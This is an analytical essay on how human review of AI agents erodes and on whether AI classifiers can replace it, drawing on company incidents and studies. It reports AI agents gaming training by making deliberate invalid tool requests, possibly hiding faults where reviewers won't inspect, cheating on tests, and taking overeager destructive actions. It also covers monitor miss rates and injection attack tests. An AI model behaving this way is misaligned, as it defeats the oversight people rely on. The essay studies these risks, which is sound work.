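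Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failure. Jackson and colleagues describe these invalid requests as deliberate. The agent needed some way to recognise tasks it would probably fail, but it didn't need any concept of a human reviewer.

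Researchers can look for signs of intent by telling the agent in some runs that the reviewer will rerun every test, and in others that the reviewer will read only a summary. If the agent admits failures only when it expects the tests to be rerun, a fixed habit of confident writing can't explain the difference. Even then, it may have learned only that summaries leave out details. The evidence of intent is stronger if the agent predicts what the reviewer won't inspect and puts the problem there, which Mitchell and colleagues warn could happen. That would be deliberate subversion, even if the agent first learned the behaviour from careless approvals.

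## Why do organisations cut human review?

Managers decide how much time reviewers get and whether anyone reviews the AI's work at all. Even a company with alert, capable reviewers will let serious errors through if it moves the reviewers to other work or gives them deadlines they can't meet.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on reviewers, and without them it would face an extra 2% chance each year of a disaster costing $100 million. On average, the reviewers save $2 million a year, twice what they cost. But only their cost appears in the accounts, because nobody can point to a disaster that didn't happen. A manager who abolishes the team and changes jobs after three years can claim $3 million in savings and has a 94% chance of leaving before the decision causes a disaster.

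The company may also bear only part of the loss. If customers and the public suffer 60% of the damage, the company's own expected loss is only $800,000 a year. Abolishing the team is then profitable even for an owner who has estimated the risk correctly.

Competition adds to the pressure. If two companies each spend three weeks reviewing a product before release, neither gains an advantage. If one stops, it releases three weeks earlier, and the other has a reason to follow. If it does, neither is ahead and both have less review, though both might have preferred to keep the three weeks. OpenAI allowed for this possibility in its safety framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could still keep its requirements, but the wording means that the least careful developer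 could affect the standards of the others.

A company can also keep a human reviewer but assign them far more items than anyone could examine. This saves nearly all the cost of proper review, and the company can still point to the person who gave approval when something goes wrong. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

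Some cuts are sensible. The saving is $2 million only if the reviewers would prevent every such disaster. If they would prevent only one in ten, they save $200,000 a year on average and cost five times that, so the company should improve or replace the review. But few companies have measured their reviewers' detection rate, so a manager usually can't tell whether a review is worth its cost.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

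Managers who have dropped a review will look at whether anything has gone wrong since. But if dropping it added a 2% chance of disaster each year, about 82% of the companies that made this mistake would still have a clean record after ten years (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82).

Suppose the managers started out undecided, giving a 50% chance that dropping the review was harmless and a 50% chance that it added the 2% risk. After ten quiet years, the chance that they added the risk is still:

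(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 45%

If a company has a 2% chance of a disaster each year, it would need nearly 150 years without one before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. By then the record would be useless, since it would describe systems the company had replaced long ago. A hundred similar companies could learn much faster by pooling their records. Together they would expect two disasters a year and have an 87% chance of at least one in the first year. But this works only if companies report their disasters, which many would rather not do.

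The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term normalisation of deviance for the way people come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven crew members. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Those flights returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

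The same thing could happen to code review in small steps. A team that requires two reviewers accepts one during a busy week, then accepts one every week, then lets programmers approve their own small changes. After each step, people cite the months without problems as a reason to go further. They compare each step only with the one before it, so the team can go from two reviewers to none without anyone having proposed that change.

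The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, applied Vaughan's concept to AI agents in June 2026. Brandwine compares reviewers to emergency room staff who run to every alarm on their first day. After enough false alarms they stop responding, and eventually a patient dies. According to Hembree, Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

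Brandwine's example is about individual discipline and Vaughan's is about a whole organisation, but in both, people learn the wrong lesson from a lack of consequences. Brandwine offered no measurements. Amazon also sells services for running AI agents, and Hembree points out that customers could run far fewer agents if a person had to approve every action.

### Anthropic makes automated approval the default

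On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, and customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. In October the company said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

In this mode, a classifier screens commands. When it blocks one, Claude looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval.

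Anthropic gave safety as one reason. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Some users had already stopped checking. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks. For engineers who had turned them off, the classifier added a check where there had been none. It has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

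The other reason for cutting review was higher output. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests, though this may overstate the effect because the most enthusiastic users of AI were probably the first to switch. Claude could also work for longer without interruption. Anthropic gains when customers give its models longer tasks, so its commercial interest and its safety argument both favoured auto mode.

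People still have to review the extra pull requests. At Nuro, another customer, agents run overnight and leave finished changes for people to review in the morning. People therefore review finished work instead of each action, and many teams already have more finished work than they can review. A morning review also comes too late to prevent irreversible damage during the night, such as the deletion of a database that has no backup.

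Anthropic did commission outside tests before making the switch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, which then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks with hidden instructions, ten times each, against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off, so the models themselves account for most of that result.

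These tests give the decision more support than most cuts to review have. But they were all run before the change, and the October announcement included no figures on harm since August. Human review of single actions now stops fewer errors by design, though users may still be safer overall if the classifier works as well in practice as it did in the tests.

### Meta lets product teams decide when to ask a person

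For years, Meta's reviewers assessed whether new features on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Product teams could not release a feature without the reviewers' approval. In 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

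Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Most of the AI's risk assessments therefore take effect without an independent person examining them.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, wrote that the aim was to "simplify decision-making". Meta also wanted to move faster because of competition from companies such as TikTok and OpenAI. The company said it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

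Both could be true, since many decisions in a sensitive area carry little risk. Who identifies the risky ones matters more. People still review some projects, but product teams now decide when to request a review. Meta judges those teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

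Companies have a reasonable case for automating some reviews. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, said a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can do only so much in a given time. Meta's reviewers could also spend longer on difficult projects if they no longer had to read the easy ones. Meta said it audits the automated decisions, but how well this protects users depends on how many decisions the audits cover and whether an auditor can stop a launch before it causes harm.

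Law appears to have limited the change in one place, the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms. According to the documents, Meta's headquarters in Ireland kept control of decisions about products and user data there. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to carry out privacy reviews, according to current and former employees, but a requirement to carry out a review does not necessarily mean that a person must do it.

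Allyn and Bond, writing during the roll-out, did not trace any specific harm to it. One former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", because outsiders examine every new Meta product closely and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. If that is right, Meta has saved time before each launch but risks more trouble afterwards. But some of the harm would fall on users and might take years to discover.

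### OpenAI shortens its tests and later slows down

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI wanted to keep up with rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI. One tester called the approach reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

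All three accounts depend on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if software does more of the work, or if the new model resembles one testers already know well. But a few days gives a person little time to find a fault that nobody has thought to test for. The testers' complaints also suggest they had not simply become more efficient.

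OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update later the same month. The evidence doesn't show that the shorter tests were to blame. Extra weeks might have helped the testers who sensed a problem to identify it, but the company would still have had to listen to them.

By contrast, OpenAI tightened its safety controls in August 2026. Its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary tests suggested that a coming model called Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded safety testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet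 stricter security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

The following month, OpenAI decided not to release a finished model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The decision shows that OpenAI does not always put speed first.

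Much of what OpenAI added in 2026 was technical security, so this was only partly a return to human review. But it shows that companies sometimes add safeguards despite competition. OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and the company had just had a public security incident. In April 2025 it had neither a result that triggered such a rule nor an incident of that size.

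### Amazon adds reviewers after outages

Sometimes a review disappears without anyone deciding to cut it. In December 2025, an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, disrupted a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to examine their costs. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that Amazon had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers using them and given the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although Amazon normally required it.

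In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same problem could occur with any programming tool or manual action, and that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. Amazon may be right that the AI was not at fault, since a person with the same permissions could have made the same change. But a reviewer might have stopped the change in either case, and this is presumably why Amazon now requires peer review.

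More serious outages followed on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two of them. On 2 March, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was part of the cause. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone changed a production system without following the formal documentation and approval process.

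Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, according to the internal documents. Engineers had to record each change in an approval tool, pass automated checks and get two people to review it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology, called this "controlled friction". He also acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

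Amazon disputes much of the press coverage. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). In its own statement, Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The statement says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

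The accounts of the new rules may be compatible, since a requirement for two reviewers on critical systems could apply to every change, regardless of how an engineer wrote it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measures as friction for software changes in high-impact areas. The accounts of what caused the outages are harder to reconcile. An early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The reference was deleted before staff met to discuss the outages, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

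Amazon had also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Layoffs can leave fewer people with the time and knowledge to review changes, but Roytburg cites no evidence that they did so at Amazon. The larger outage is good evidence that skipping an approval process can be expensive, but weak evidence about AI, because Amazon denies that AI played any part and nobody has shown otherwise.

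Brandwine criticised human approval three months later, at a company that had just added more of it. The two positions are at least partly compatible, because two colleagues can manage to examine one change to the checkout system, but one person cannot manage to review hundreds of an agent's steps. Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which every agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it was working for, and that person remains responsible for any outage the agent causes. This makes it harder to blame a reviewer who had no time to look, but holding someone responsible afterwards does not stop the error.

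Amazon had both the information and the motive to restore review quickly, because lost orders show up within minutes and it pays for them itself. A company that damages its users' privacy may have neither. Companies have the least incentive to correct a bad cut when the harm appears slowly, is hard to trace or falls on other people. These four companies can't be used to estimate how often such cuts go uncorrected, because their decisions are known from company announcements or from employees who talked to journalists, and cuts that nobody disclosed are missing.

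### How reliance on AI can wear down safeguards

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI company could lose human oversight without choosing to. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers looked for routes to harm that the argument might have missed. In one of them, over-reliance on AI wears down a company's safety mechanisms.

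A software team first gives the AI low-risk work such as documentation and unit tests, which check small parts of a program. The AI does this well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks its work less closely. Later the team gives it tasks that senior engineers used to do, and gradually supervises those less too. Eventually the AI writes most of the new software and may rewrite large parts of the existing systems. AI research could follow the same course, with a model that starts as an assistant and ends up running much of the development process.

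To control a system, people must understand its state and be able to step in when it goes wrong. Both become harder as fewer people understand what the AI has built. Barrett and colleagues call the result a functional loss of control. They stress that it can happen even with a fully aligned model, because the AI only has to be able to act autonomously, which is why companies buy agents. Safeguards may also stop fitting the system they protect. For instance, a monitoring tool designed for the old code might not cover the parts an AI has since rewritten. The danger is greatest when this happens to the tools that test models for safety or protect them from attack.

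Each step in this sequence relies on the AI's good record, which has the same weakness as ten quiet years. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a serious error. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is below about 0.3% per task. That may be good enough for a team that gives it another 1,000 tasks and checks them. But if the team gives it 100,000 tasks a year and stops checking, the same record is compatible with up to about 300 serious errors a year. The record also provides no evidence of how the agent would perform on harder tasks it has not yet tried.

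Barrett and colleagues consider this pathway "highly plausible" unless a company has robust oversight and controls. They point out that organisations have drifted this way even in industries with decades of experience managing dangerous systems. But this is a judgement, and they give no probability. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, developed the pathways partly by brainstorming, and had little contact with DeepMind. They did not observe the company's engineers at work, so the review is not evidence that DeepMind has started to drift.

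They also criticise the safety case for not specifying what human oversight of the model would involve in practice. The omission makes drift harder to detect. If a company has written down that two engineers must read every change to its safety tests, anyone can check whether they still do. If it has promised only "human oversight", it can go from a careful reading by two engineers to a glance by one without breaking its promise.

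## What keeps review working, and can an AI reviewer replace the human one?

A company that notices its review getting weaker can try to raise the share of work that people examine, the share of errors they recognise in it, or the chance that an objection leads to action. The share of errors stopped is the product of these three, so it is usually best to start with the lowest. If reviewers examine 90% of an agent's work, recognise 15% of the serious errors in it and always get a correction, they stop 13.5% of serious errors. Examining everything would raise that to only 15%, while recognising twice as many of the errors they see would raise it to 27%.

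Mitchell and colleagues list, but do not test, more than twenty possible remedies, most of them taken from research on attention, automation and interface design. They introduce two themselves: tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's writing gets easier to skim as its users tire. The others have some research behind them, but little of it involves people who supervise AI agents.

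### Choosing what people look at

Reviewers can give more attention to risky work if the agent stops asking for approval of safe work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what an agent may do without approval. Claude Code's auto mode has such rules. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can inspect the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier.

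Turan's fatigue model supports sending reviewers fewer requests, but in Yan's experiment people who saw fewer did not catch more of the bad ones. Choosing which requests to send is also hard. When Turan had software score actions for risk, any cut-off that caught every dangerous action also sent practically every safe one to the reviewer. A rule based on whether someone can undo the action avoids some of this guesswork, although a harmless-looking script can still do something irreversible.

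People can also review larger units of work. In batch review, the agent finishes a logical piece of work, then shows all the changes together. This could have exposed the raw invoice rows in Hossain and Shayoni's scenario. In plan review, people judge the plan before the work starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, so reviewing a plan may make people think harder about what they want.

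However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, and reviewers see a finished batch only after the agent has acted. A team could approve the plan, restrict the agent to reversible actions, and then compare the batch with the plan. This should work better than either review alone, but its detection rate is unknown.

### Helping reviewers recognise errors

In pre-commitment, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A recruiter might rate an application and then look at the AI's score. If the recruiter saw a score of 9 out of 10 first, they would anchor on it and give a rating closer to 9. The record also lets the organisation measure automation bias.

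Pre-commitment takes time. A programmer can't say what a 500-line change should look like without working out much of it, so the AI saves little effort. An organisation could ask for independent judgements in a random tenth of cases, which would be enough to measure how readily its reviewers defer to the AI.

Extra effort can weaken review if only one choice requires it. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer figures when each rejection required a correction. Pre-commitment avoids this because reviewers do the same work whether they approve or reject. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so a company whose agent requires extra effort risks losing customers to one whose agent doesn't.

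Explanations from the AI are a doubtful remedy because they can be wrong and can also anchor the reviewer's judgment. Facts about the action seem to help more, as they did in Hossain and Shayoni's experiment. Anthropic similarly built its automated classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In tests, the classifier was worse at judging overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool output.

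Planted errors measure the detection rate and may also raise it, since a reviewer who finds a fault every week has a reason to keep looking. Airport security uses the same method, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

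A few misses are weak evidence about one reviewer, though. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 20% to 60%. If a team catches 80 of 200, its rate is probably between 33% and 47%. Planted errors are therefore better for judging a review process than for ranking the people in it. They also have to resemble the errors that matter, and the organisation must be able to remove every one before it does harm.

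Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the data in performance reviews. Reviewers can also game it. If an organisation flags every review shorter than a minute, they can leave the window open for a minute before clicking "approve". Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce both problems but make it harder to notice that one person needs a break.

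Breaks and shorter shifts deal with tiredness, but Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session, so rest alone is not enough. People can also rotate between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Working without AI gives them practice they would otherwise lose. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that organisations should require such practice, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Moving people between teams is riskier because a newcomer may be more alert but understand less of the work.

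### Making objections count

Role separation moves the decision from the agent's user to someone who gains nothing from approval. Mitchell and colleagues would combine this with removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, but there is little evidence for either step.

An independent reviewer also knows less about what the user wanted. Only the user can say whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server. It would make sense for the user to judge intent and someone else to judge safety, at least for actions that could affect other people.

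Role separation has one advantage over pre-commitment and questions on the screen. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on how well the reviewer is thinking at that moment. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and later audits don't either, so they should also keep working when the reviewer's judgement gets worse.

Objections also achieve more if someone can still reverse the action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports tests in which agents worked without an approval step in YoloFS, a file system that let them undo their own changes. Among runs with a dangerous task, 3 of the 66 in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

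The agents decided when to undo a change, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, an agent that notices it has deleted the wrong file can repair the damage only if it can recover the file. Undoing a change doesn't help if nobody notices the damage, or if a password has already leaked outside the company.

### What laws and agreements require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the output. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

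These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier delayed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. These include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 14. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, the new date is in August 2028. An ordinary coding agent falls into neither group.

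Even when Article 14 applies, it will not guarantee a good detection rate. A company can train its overseers about automation bias and give them a prominent override button, and they may still approve nearly every error. *The oversight paradox* argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to do so. It proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

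In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) goes further. He examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the reviewer. Suppose a welfare office wants to use an algorithm that wrongly rejects one applicant in ten. If a caseworker checks every decision, the office can point to that check instead of defending the error rate, even if the caseworker corrects almost none of the errors.

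Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then be able to examine both before the agency goes ahead.

This argument is strongest when an organisation can use a system only because weak oversight is in place. It is weaker when the organisation would use the system anyway, since removing even a poor reviewer would let a few more errors through. But Green's demand for evidence makes sense in both cases. An employer that relies on human review to satisfy Article 14 could be required to plant errors and publish how many its reviewers catch.

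Six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

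The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. However, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

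Auditors could detect erosion in a company's review process by planting errors in the work that reaches its reviewers and counting how many get through. They will miss it if they only read the company's procedures.

### If a classifier catches more, why keep the person?

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. Repairing human review may look pointless if software does the job better.

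In the same data, inattentive people added little to the classifier. It let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. But they refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those that it missed, so people and software tended to miss the same commands.

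The best reason to keep a human reviewer is that a careful one may catch errors the classifier misses. The classifier, whose error rates Anthropic published in March 2026, works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict on each action and blocks uncertain cases. If the filter blocks an action, the model evaluates it again, this time with reasoning before the decision.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
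|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous in the same way as the overeager ones. The fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and 9 dangerous ones, while both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones. A person could replace the second stage by checking everything the fast filter blocks, but to match it they would have to recognise about 89% of the dangerous actions among some 860 blocked ones. No group in the experiments on manual approval reached that rate.

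The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. A person has an advantage in judging what the user agreed to, particularly if that person is the user, who knows what the instruction meant.

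Anthropic wrote that the classifier is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August 2026 it still advised users to check changes to such infrastructure by hand. The classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions. If a careful engineer catches 60% of those, about 7% get past both. An engineer can probably review five changes a week that carefully, but not 500 a day.

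Some automated reviewers are far worse than Anthropic's. In one set of tests in *Shall We Approve?*, a system called TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands, and at least one command in 87% of the tasks. But it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and it wrongly blocked 8.8% of their harmless counterparts. A manager who saw only how often it intervened might think it was very strict.

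### Do AI reviewers share the errors of the models they check?

An overeager agent might read "clean up old branches" as permission to delete them from the shared server. A classifier trained by the same company on similar data might read the instruction the same way and allow the deletion. In March 2026, the classifier in auto mode was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were accurate. Replacing an AI reviewer with a more accurate model may therefore reduce its errors but make the remaining ones more like those of the model it checks.

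Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more AI reviewers. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. By this formula, the ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

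*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, about 2.2 independent votes from nine models in seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member.

A different kind of AI reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster systems called decision models on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning and instructions to avoid its known weaknesses. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters who supplied the correct grades sometimes disagreed with each other.

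All four studies compared AI systems with each other on questions or grading tasks. None measured whether a reviewer is more likely to miss a dangerous action by an agent from its own model family. Researchers could collect dangerous actions from agents built on two companies' models, then have a classifier from each company check both sets. If each classifier missed more of the actions by its own company's agents, customers would have good reason to buy the agent and the reviewer from different companies. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to assume that an AI reviewer will catch fewer of its own family's errors than one would expect from its general score.

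### Who reviews the reviewer?

AI companies already use AI to check work that people would struggle to read in full. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts of AI research agents for cheating, such as extracting the answers to a test from a remote server. The model found attempts in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the search had caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to mention such attempts in their written reasoning. It warned that future models might not.

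No one can tell from the 39 cases how many others the monitor missed. To estimate that, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If they read 300 carefully and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the passed transcripts, or roughly 16, contained any. Reading 300 would give the same 1% limit if the agents produced 100,000 transcripts, but 1% would then be 1,000 transcripts. Sampling therefore works well for checking for common faults but not for ruling out a rare one that could be disastrous.

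*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends a similar check for panels of AI judges. Testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers can show how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. But someone has to supply those answers, and people can do that much more easily for a dangerous shell command than for research proposals like those in *TASTE*.

Checking an AI reviewer takes fewer people than checking everything it reviews, but they need at least as much skill. For example, when auto mode falls back on manual approval, the user has to judge an unusual situation after a long time without having to approve anything, which is the position Bainbridge described. Managers can also cut human sampling of the AI reviewer's work as quietly as they cut the original review. A company could make such a cut visible by publishing how many items people sampled each month and how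 many errors the AI reviewer missed.

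## Could erosion alone lead to a catastrophe?

Most errors that get past reviewers do limited damage. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in one outage, but the site recovered. A missed error becomes a catastrophe only if it does enormous damage before anyone can stop it, or if people lose the ability to undo it.

Erosion of review could lead to a catastrophe in three ways. Reviewers might miss an honest mistake that causes a huge accident in a critical system, such as a power grid. Weak review might also fail to stop a misaligned model or a human attacker that stronger review would have stopped. Or people might hand over so many small decisions to AI that they can no longer change the course of important institutions.

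The possible damage differs between these routes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "existential" for outcomes that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A blackout that killed thousands of people would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but the survivors could rebuild.

### An unnoticed error in a critical system

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many computers that had already installed it needed repair by hand. AI had no known part in this, but an AI agent could make a similar mistake.

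Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a year to the software of a power grid, and one change in 10,000 contains a fault that could cause a long blackout. If human review stops 70% of these faults, and tests and staged releases stop 95% of the rest, such a blackout happens about once in 670 years. If review erodes until it stops only 10%, the blackout happens about once in 220 years. If the agents also make ten times as many changes, it happens about once in 22 years.

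These figures are invented, but they show that erosion is most dangerous where people still check carefully, because a better review prevents more accidents. Losing a review that stops 70% of faults multiplies the number of accidents by 3.3, and losing one that stops 99% multiplies it by 100. Losing one that stops 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, raises it by only 16%.

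Some faults may be invisible to any single reviewer. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. For example, a fuel supplier's agent might raise prices when orders increase, while several power companies' agents order early when prices rise. Each order looks sensible to the person checking it, but together the agents could create a shortage.

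Erosion alone could plausibly cause a large accident. Extinction is much less likely, because a visible disaster gives everyone a reason to find the fault, and nothing prevents them from fixing it.

### When the error is in safety research

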